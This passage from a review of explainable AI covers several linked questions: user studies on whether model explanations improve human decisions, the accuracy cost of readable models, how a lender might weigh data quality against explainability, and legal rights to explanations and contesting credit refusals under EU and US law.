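These heatmaps correctly pointed outside the lungs, because the model relied on bone density. According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A doctor may see a bright patch over a bone without concluding that she should disregard the rating.

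### Data scientists who explained away the fault

People who build models should be better at reading explanations. In 2020, *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, tested 11 data scientists at a large technology company with models that predict who earns over $50,000, trained on American census records. Six used the readable type of model that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia, which has one curve per input. The other five used SHAP with a different model. The researchers added common faults to the records and asked questions that should have led participants to them.

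Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate categories for the same thing. The researchers had also changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless developers do when values are missing. Four participants questioned the resulting spike in predicted income at 38, but another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

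In a follow-up survey, 197 data scientists saw either real explanations or scrambled ones, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. Those who saw scrambled explanations had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw real ones, and no more likely to mention a suspicion about the data or the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. The readable models' one clear advantage was that people answered questions about their charts more accurately than questions about SHAP's.

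Neither study had a group without explanations, so Kaur and colleagues can't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. But their result weakens the case that explanations alone will expose bad data, at least when readers aren't already looking for a problem.

### Can a person and a model beat the better of the two?

Explanations could still help people decide, case by case, whether to accept a model's advice. Most early experiments tested this poorly because their models were much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model 74.6%. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the model more will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

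Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each group. The workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions like those on the American law-school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

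On beer reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, more than either alone. People who also saw the words behind the model's answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the model's answer and confidence.

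Those averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. As an invented example, suppose the model is right on 42 of 50 reviews, and a person who sees no explanations gets 40 of those 42 right and 4 of the other 8. If explanations lead her to accept one more correct answer and one more wrong one, she gets 41 and 3, so her total is still 44 even though she now relies too much on the model.

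This would not have shown up in a satisfaction survey. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw highlights chosen by a human expert said the model's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. On logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%.

### Were the explanations or the tasks to blame?

Defenders of explanation methods can argue that the explanations were poor or that the tasks left no room for explanations to help. In the apartment experiments, the explanation was faithful, because people saw the model's actual formula. It may still have been presented badly, and the success of the warning suggests that presentation matters.

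Bansal and colleagues tested whether better-written explanations would help. For the reviews, one of the researchers replaced LIME's highlights with a convincing phrase picked by hand, and accuracy didn't significantly improve. For the logic questions, they condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers. But these explanations didn't describe how the model had reached its answer, so they were plausible but not faithful. When the model is wrong, a better argument for its answer is more misleading. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that explanations that are both clear and faithful would help.

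The quality of an explanation does make some difference. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, found that incorrect explanations affected both how much people relied on a model and how well they performed when using it.

The objection about tasks is harder to dismiss. Bansal and colleagues removed the most obvious handicaps by matching the model's accuracy to people's, telling workers after each answer whether they were right, and paying a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the model on the reviews. (Only 10 of the 74 studies in one review gave any participants such feedback.) But results still varied between tasks. On book reviews, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could already spot the model's mistakes on those reviews, and seeing obvious mistakes may have taught them to be wary. None of these tasks resembles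 weeks of work with the same model, either.

### Newer trials and language models

Pooled results fit the older pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) analysed 106 experiments on AI assistance in general. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A 2026 meta-analysis of explanations, with 4,589 participants, found that adding them to AI advice produced only a small gain. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

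Medical experiments also show that a model's advice helps doctors more than explanations of that advice do. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The increase from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

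In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a model's advice improved detection but the explanations added nothing measurable, so the study supports a narrower claim than its title. The 121 participants detected about 10% of the patients who had strep throat when they used a standard clinical rule, and 60–62% when they had the model's advice. They did about equally well with the advice whether they saw the contribution of each input, similar cases, or only information about the model's performance.

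Language models can now write a fluent argument for almost any answer, much like the arguments Bansal and colleagues wrote by hand. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of its predictions. The researchers expected more persuasive text to make people follow the model more and decide less accurately, and neutral explanations to do no better than a prediction alone. The earlier logic-question results fit the expected rise in reliance, but the harm and benefit in that experiment roughly cancelled out.

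In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, with explanations from one of four systems. A pilot had suggested that explanations from some systems favoured the answer "human". Because people had written half the texts, this bias could raise accuracy on those, lower it on the rest and leave the average unchanged. The researchers therefore let the effect of the explanations differ between the two kinds of text in their analysis. Hypotheses and a pilot are not enough to extend the older findings to language models with confidence, but they show why a trial should report accuracy separately for cases where the explanation points to the right answer and cases where it points to the wrong one.

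### When checking is cheap

Some experiments have found benefits. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites work by Wang and Yin on predicting re-arrest, in which scores for each input helped people understand the model and judge when to trust it, provided they knew something about the subject. It also cites an experiment on predicting incomes. When the model was right, people who saw similar examples did better than people with no AI, though the improvement could have come from the model's advice rather than the examples. When the model was wrong, scores for each input tended to make people rely on it too much.

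An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem. Suppose a loan officer needs 30 minutes to assess an application from scratch. If the explanation is "missed a payment in March", she can check the bank statement in two minutes. If it is "district B, −12 points", she can't confirm or refute it from the file, so she must either do the full assessment or trust the model. Facts that are easy to check are also the ones a refused applicant could most easily challenge. But confirming the missed payment doesn't show that the model used it or that it justifies a refusal.

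This may be why the arguments on the logic questions misled people. To find the flaw in an argument for one answer, a reader has to do much of the reasoning that the question requires. But making an explanation easy to check isn't enough by itself. A clinician can see at a glance that a heatmap highlights bone instead of lung, yet the biased models still misled clinicians who were shown that heatmap.

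Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and warning them about unusual cases. Neither change depends on a better explanation, and the lender could adopt both. The warning worked in their fourth experiment, but the researchers had chosen the unusual apartments themselves. The lender would need a second model to recognise unusual applications, and its officers might become less careful with any that this model missed.

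## When effort is limited, should explainability or data quality come first?

In most experiments, explanations did little to improve people's decisions, which may be a reason for a lender to spend its money on data instead. But developers can also use explanations to find faults in a model, and people disagree about how useful that is. Some hold that a well-tested model trained on sound data needs no explanation. Rudin wants models that people can read whenever the stakes are high. Others think explainability and data quality support each other, because faults in the data are harder to notice when nobody can read the model.

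### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Defenders of the data-and-testing view argue that hospitals can use a model they don't understand if tests show that it works, as doctors have done with some drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled explanation, relying on evidence that patients got better. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two models because doctors can't follow it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the rejected model would have avoided.

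Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed removing more tissue would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was sound, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care, which nobody had tested it for. Better records might also have solved the problem. If they had included each patient's treatment, and some asthma patients had gone without intensive care, even a simple model could have learned how dangerous that was.

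The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, though. Drug trials randomly assign patients to treatments and track how they fare, while developers often test models only on old records. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test. Defenders of this view therefore ask developers to state the exact task, test the model on data from several places, run a trial against usual care and keep checking the model's accuracy afterwards.

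Even a trial can miss a fault that affects few people. If 1% of the patients in a 2,000-person trial are pregnant, that is only 20 people, too few to reveal a moderate rise in deaths among them. Critics add that patients' outcomes depend on how clinicians use a model as well as on its accuracy, so a slightly less accurate model that clinicians understand could do more good. The experiments on users only weakly support this.

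### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data: tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of arrests.

One of her examples is a model with three rules. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or if the defendant has more than three previous offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS with its 130 or more entries. An algorithm chose them by minimising

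share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases, or 100 out of 10,000. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result alone doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine-learning model. But Rudin also reports that readable machine-learning methods predict re-arrest about as well as standard ones.

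Credit scoring gives similar evidence. In 2018 FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as opaque ones on FICO's data, and a team that included her won a prize with such a model.

She accepts that readable models take more computation and more knowledge of the subject, and that an opaque model is much easier to build when the data are clean, complete and free of hidden influences. So the lender has the most reason to build a readable model when it doubts its records.

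Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, likewise want policy on high-risk uses to distinguish readable models from explanations added afterwards. They run a company that develops technology in this field.

### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, presents the common belief that more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret, but *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability contentious. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks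 in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It rated the methods using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time.

Of the three methods below, only the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is readable. It has one curve per input, like the newer pneumonia model. LightGBM adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

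| | LightGBM | EBM | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,532 | 1,292 | 919 |
| Average amount by which the best method's error was lower | 8.3% | 14.4% | 30.6% |
| Approximate error if the best method's error is 100 | 109 | 117 | 144 |

The last row is a rough calculation that assumes the averages hold for every dataset. LightGBM should beat the EBM about 80% of the time, but the EBM's error is only about 7% larger. If wrong loan decisions followed the same ratio, a lender that made 100 mistakes with LightGBM would make about 107 with an EBM and 132 with a linear model. These results show a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but a small one for the EBM. The benchmark combines several fitted copies of a model, so its EBM may be harder to read than a single one.

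Opaque methods have improved since then. The leading ones are now tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables. They can predict the missing answers in a new table from its labelled rows, without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) claims that its best version leads every model outside its own family by more than 200 rating points. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own model, reproduces a later ranking of 99 methods in which the best has 1,957 points. If the EBM still had 1,292 points, the best method should beat it about 98% of the time, though ratings can shift as new methods join.

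One of the new designs offers a partial explanation. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the network's last step with a weighted average of the training labels, so the lender could see which old loans counted most towards a refusal. Across 55 datasets, the model was 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of the opaque network it builds on. But a network that nobody can interpret still determines which loans resemble the applicant's.

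Erickson and colleagues chose datasets for which a random split into training and test records made sense, but lenders usually train on old loans and then score new applicants. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and unfamiliar groups. CatBoost, a method similar to LightGBM, has 1,169 points on this benchmark and a linear model has 949, so CatBoost should win about 78% of the time. In the 2025 ranking, LightGBM's lead over the linear model implied that it would win 97% of the time. The difference may mean that complicated models lose some of their advantage when conditions change, but the two benchmarks also contain different datasets and methods.

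Choosing a readable model also takes some trial and error. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable models on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas predicted numbers best. For yes-or-no answers, such as whether a borrower will repay, no stable ranking emerged. Billa and colleagues didn't test opaque models, but they cite *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), as strong evidence against that trade-off.

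A lender can't tell from these averages what it would lose on its own loans. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model, then trying one that fits curves, then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step.

### Many equally good models

Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 past loans and each gets 850 right. If the models make their mistakes on entirely different borrowers, they disagree about 300 people, and the decision for each of those people depends on which model the lender happened to choose.

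This is bad news for a refused applicant, but Rudin uses it to argue that accurate, readable models often exist. The set of all models with close to the best accuracy is called the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

The points score shows why size matters. Suppose the lender wants every number in its formula to be a multiple of 5. If every deduction between 12 and 18 points for district B gives almost the same accuracy, the lender can use 15. If only deductions between 13.2 and 13.4 points give that accuracy, no multiple of 5 will work.

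Limited data widen the range of good models. With 1,000 test loans and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, so the lender can't reliably tell which of two models with similar accuracy is better. Many defaults also follow from illness or job loss that even a more complicated model couldn't predict from an application form.

Rudin offers this as a theory. It gives developers a reason to search for a simple model but doesn't prove that they will find one. A million models could perform well on a dataset and all be complicated. Collecting more records can also show that models that had seemed equally good differ, and the simple one may turn out to be worse.

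### Why this doesn't yet extend to language models

Income and debt already mean something to a person, but a single pixel in a photograph does not, so a short list of rules about pixels would not be useful. Rudin describes a partial solution for images, in which a network compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts from its training images. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat look like those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from, but the measure of similarity was itself learned by a network.

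Language models have a similar problem with tokens, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. They also need a huge store of facts and patterns to write whole passages on almost any subject. Training from different starting weights gives different networks, so there may be many equally good language models, but that doesn't mean any of them is small enough for a person to read. No known model that a person could read performs nearly as well.

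A lender can still limit what it uses a language model for. It could use the model to extract income and debts from an applicant's documents, have a clerk check those figures, and make the decision with a points score. The model would remain opaque, but its mistakes would appear as wrong entries that the clerk or the applicant could correct.

### Reading a model to repair its data

Rudin became interested in readable models while working on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were messy and included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct problems in the dataset and discover false assumptions about how the data had arisen, which led to much larger gains. The team's most accurate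 models were simple.

This case supports the view that explainability and data quality complement each other, though it is one participant's account and she gives no figure for the gains. Rudin also cites a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which describes the equipment. She says an interpretable or even an explained model would have made this impossible to miss. The experiments on planted shortcuts suggest she is too confident about explained models, because saliency maps often failed to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

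Readable models have limits too. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges that missing values and biased labels challenge any method. Checking the data directly can also miss faults. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that automatic checks can't detect a misplaced lane marking in laser scans of a road.

### An invented budget

Suppose the lender has 20,000 past loans and a clerk needs 3 minutes to check each label. Checking them all takes 1,000 hours. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the clerk corrects 1,000 labels, or one an hour.

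The lender could instead pay an analyst to spend 100 hours auditing the model with explanation methods. The audit might expose a shortcut that affects 2,000 records. If its chance of success is p, it repairs 2,000p records on average, while the clerk would correct 100 labels in the same time. Counting records alone, the audit wins when

2,000p > 100, or p > 5%

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

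| Assumption | Chance of success the audit needs |
|---|---|
| Original example | 5% |
| The lender can repair only half of the shortcuts it finds | 10% |
| The clerk checks suspicious labels first | 22% |
| The model is readable, so the audit takes 5 hours | 0.25% |

For the third row, suppose software flags 800 suspicious labels and half of them are wrong, roughly the share that crowd workers confirmed in the study of test sets. The clerk checks all 800 in 40 hours and corrects the 400 wrong ones, then finds about 38 more errors among the other labels in the remaining 60 hours. The last row shows a practical advantage of a readable model: looking for odd rules takes very little time.

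Counting records also treats every error as equally harmful, but systematic errors usually do more damage than random ones. Suppose 80% of borrowers in every district repay if they receive reminders. If clerks record 5% of outcomes wrongly at random, the files show a repayment rate of 77% in every district (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05), so no district looks worse than another.

Suppose the clerks make no mistakes, but the missing reminders lower repayment in district B to 60%. This causes 400 extra defaults among the district's 2,000 loans, fewer than half as many as the 1,000 random errors. But a lender that requires an expected repayment rate of 70% would refuse everyone in district B. The clerk could check all 2,000 labels without finding an error, because the borrowers recorded as defaulting really did miss their payments.

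That makes the audit look better, but its chance of success may be low. Kaur and colleagues tested data scientists, who noticed fewer than half of the planted faults even when questions pointed towards them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did find a tag that nobody had suspected, but one success doesn't show how many audits find nothing. These studies don't give a reliable value of p for the lender's model.

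The lender can learn more before it commits the whole budget. In 10 hours the clerk can check 200 randomly chosen labels. If 10 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 9%. A chart of repayment by district and year would take a few more hours and might lead someone to the missing reminders, even if nobody can explain the model. The best use of the remaining money depends on the lender's problem.

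| Situation | What the evidence favours first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known type of fault, such as misrecorded payments | Data quality | The lender can search for the fault directly and measure the gain on corrected test data. |
| Unknown fault | A readable model if it costs little accuracy; otherwise tests on outside data, followed by an explanation audit | Odd rules are cheap to spot in a readable model. Outside tests can show that something is wrong, and explanations may help to identify it. |
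| Shifting population | Data quality | Only new records can show how new applicants behave. A readable model can help developers guess which rules will fail. |
| Contested individual decision | Explainability, plus a check of that person's record | A low average error rate doesn't tell an applicant why the lender refused her or whether her own entries are right. |
| General-purpose language model | Data quality and tests of the finished model's behaviour | No readable substitute exists. Filtering can remove some knowledge, but harmless-looking data can have effects that only testing reveals. |

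## What do laws require, and can current methods supply it?

A lender that invests in better records may still have to explain its decisions, because several laws entitle refused applicants to reasons. Some of these laws also give people rights over their own data, which can be more useful for getting a refusal reversed.

### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information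 about the logic involved".

Often one company calculates a score and another refuses the customer, so it is unclear which of them made the decision. The EU's highest court addressed this in a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, which the law firm Arthur Cox describes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

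*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what the information must contain. It is a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law national courts must follow. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and showed her a score that indicated very good credit. According to the Austrian court, the actual assessment had led to the opposite conclusion.

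An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of answers that earn the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. Even if its model is complicated, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

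The words "actually applied" almost make faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender that uses a points score can meet it in a few lines. A lender that uses a network can't describe the network's principles nearly as well, but the court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The lender can work this out accurately by running the changed application through the network.

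The customer also needs some assurance that the explanation is true. The CJEU held that a separate part of Article 15 lets her check that her personal data are correct, but it did not say she must be able to test the explanation against the model. If a company claims that the necessary information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override her right of access.

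Enforcement is slow. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get the explanation.

### New rights for borrowers from November 2026

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies from 20 November 2026. It mostly excludes credit agreements that already exist on that date, according to the text on the legal website Lawplayer. Each EU country implements the directive through its own laws, so the procedure may differ.

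Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions based solely on such processing. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's score, reads the file and refuses the applicant. The lender might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a person made the decision, but it still owes the applicant the rights in Article 18(8).

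According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her that she has these rights.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate data on a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and bars them from using social networks as a source. A lender that makes a mistake in the applicant's favour can't later cancel the loan or worsen its terms because of it, unless the applicant knowingly withheld or falsified information.

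A right to a review doesn't guarantee a different answer, because the reviewer could read the same score and file and refuse the applicant again. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, argues that the new safeguards may have only a limited effect for consumers.

### The AI Act has more detailed rules for data than for explanations

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to explainability.

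| | Article 10: data | Article 13: transparency | Article 86: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The system's provider, usually its developer | The provider | The organisation that uses the system |
| Who benefits directly | People the system will assess | The organisation that uses the system | A person whom a decision seriously affects |
| What the article requires | Relevant, representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible, with checks for bias and gaps | Enough transparency and instructions to interpret the output and use it properly | A clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
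| What it leaves open | How many errors are acceptable | Which explanation method to use | How anyone should test whether the account is faithful |

Article 10 is much more detailed than Article 86. It lists steps such as labelling, cleaning and updating records, and it requires developers to consider where data came from and why they were first collected. The list covers label errors, missing groups and records of unknown origin. A check for bias might reveal the effect of the missing payment reminders in district B, but only if someone thinks to compare districts.

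But Article 10 covers only the data that developers use to train and test a system. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income after the lender has started using the model, the applicant has to rely on other rights, such as her right under the GDPR to see and correct her data.

The law sets no threshold for meeting either the explainability duties or the data duties. Walke and colleagues, cited by Leue and colleagues, conclude that the Act's rules are so abstract that it is hard to define specific measures of explainability. Data duties are easier to turn into measurements, because a developer can check a sample of labels and report the error rate.

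The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a separate chapter of the Act, so a delay to Articles 10 and 13 doesn't by itself delay that right. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a refused borrower may have to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

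### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law requires something narrower. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people who are refused credit to reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may request them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

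The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 61 points, made up of the starting 50, plus 37 for income, minus 22 for debt and minus 4 for district. The table applies both methods to the applicant with 55 points.

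| Factor | Her points | Difference from all applicants | Difference from people who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | +5 | +3 |
| Debt | −20 | −4 | +2 |
| District B | −15 | −12 | −11 |

The first method gives her address and debt as reasons, while the second gives only her address. Both comparisons are correct, and the first produces the same numbers as SHAP with independent replacement. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender would need an attribution method to rank them. Krishna and colleagues found that these methods often produce different rankings, so the reasons in the letter may depend on which software the lender bought.

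An applicant who receives the correct reasons for a refusal still doesn't know whether it was justified. If the letter says she was refused because she lives in district B, and she does live there, she has nothing to correct.

### What would make a refusal wrong?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what evidence should persuade a lender to reverse a decision. It distinguishes contestability from recourse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, such as how much debt to pay off, while someone who contests a decision claims that it was wrong.

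They judge a decision by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who they are, so it sets a threshold, τ, and accepts anyone whose probability of repaying is higher. Let p(x) be the true probability for people with an applicant's details x. The model only has an estimate, p̂, and a file, x̃, that may contain mistakes:

the lender should accept her if p(x) > τ

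the lender does accept her if p̂(x̃) > τ

Suppose the threshold is 70%. If 75% of people with her true details repay but the model estimates 65%, the lender has broken its own rule by refusing her. If 65% is the true figure, the lender has followed its rule, but she may still be one of the 65 in every 100 who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call the first refusal epistemically contestable, and they call any refusal normatively contestable if the person would have repaid. They also define two weaker levels, which concern mistakes about people similar to her.

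| Level | What has gone wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details justify acceptance | Wrong entries in her file, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender would make a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |
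| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse this applicant's refusal. The usual explanation methods reach only the bottom two.

### Why a strange explanation isn't enough

Legal scholars Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could contest decisions by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested the idea on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 applicants with 20 inputs each. They trained a large decision tree that rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344, but a counterfactual showed that it would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight, which would mean that asking for more money made her a safer borrower.

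If two such similar applications deserve the same answer, the tree got one of them wrong. But the mistake may have been accepting the larger loan, in which case refusing the smaller one was correct.

Suppose each applicant has a single input x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment is x, and the lender accepts anyone above 50%. The model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it doesn't work correctly in either half of the range.

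- *Counterfactual.* An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and a refusal. At 0.26 she would get 52% and be accepted. The two cases are close, but their true probabilities are 20% and 26%, so the lender should refuse both.
- *LIME.* An applicant at 0.60 gets an estimate of 80%. Around her, the estimate falls as x rises, though the true probability goes up. The model is inaccurate, but it still makes the right decision for everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

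Anchors, another method by LIME's inventors, finds conditions that almost guarantee the same decision for similar cases. In the German data, a smaller tree refused everyone with a low current-account status and a loan longer than 31.5 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with a rule of thumb that people with enough savings should get long loans. Ten people in the training data met both sets of conditions. If the rule of thumb is right, the tree is wrong about those ten, but an applicant with few savings can't use their cases to overturn her own refusal.

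An applicant who does have enough savings is in a better position. If the rule is sufficient for acceptance, her refusal was wrong, and she doesn't need Anchors to prove that. But it is difficult to show that the rule is correct.

The large tree is also an extreme example. The researchers let it grow without limits so that it would overfit, and it was correct 68% of the time on test data, while accepting every applicant would have been correct about 70% of the time. A competent lender's model should produce fewer absurd explanations, but the logical point still applies, since nearly every model is wrong about somebody.

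### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that an input value is wrong. Suppose the file says that the applicant with 55 points owes £10,000, but £3,000 of that is a loan she has already repaid. Her true score is 50 + 40 − 14 − 15 = 61, which is above the pass mark. If the lender trusts its model, it has to accept her. She needs to see the entries in her file, prove the correct value and have the lender rerun the application, but nobody has to explain how the model works.

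The applicant can also bring evidence that the model doesn't consider. She could show that she repaid a larger loan from another bank, and a student whose work software flags for cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the principle that people should base beliefs on all available evidence, and they offer a proof that decisions based on more information are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less.

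That proof works for a lender that accepts anyone more likely than not to repay, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, and 75% of a group of 1,000 applicants would repay. It accepts them all and makes 250 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 500 people with an 85% chance of repaying and 500 with a 65% chance. The lender accepts the first half, of whom 75 default, and refuses the second half, of whom 325 would have repaid, so it now makes 400 mistakes. The evidence is still valuable to the lender, which cares more about defaults than wrongful refusals, because defaults have fallen from 250 to 75. But more evidence can increase the number of people wrongly refused, in this case from 0 to 325.

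The lender has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant also has to persuade someone that the other bank's letter raises her chance of repaying enough to change the decision. That is easier if the model is known to be weak or her score is close to the pass mark.

Disagreement between equally good models is the third kind. The lender could train 100 models in the same way, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values, and count how many would accept her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

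chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

If 30 of the 100 models accept her and 70 refuse, the bound is 30%, because 30 models are wrong if she should be refused and 70 are wrong if she should be accepted. Provided her file is correct, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The bound doesn't show which group is right, so it is a better reason to review the refusal than to reverse it.

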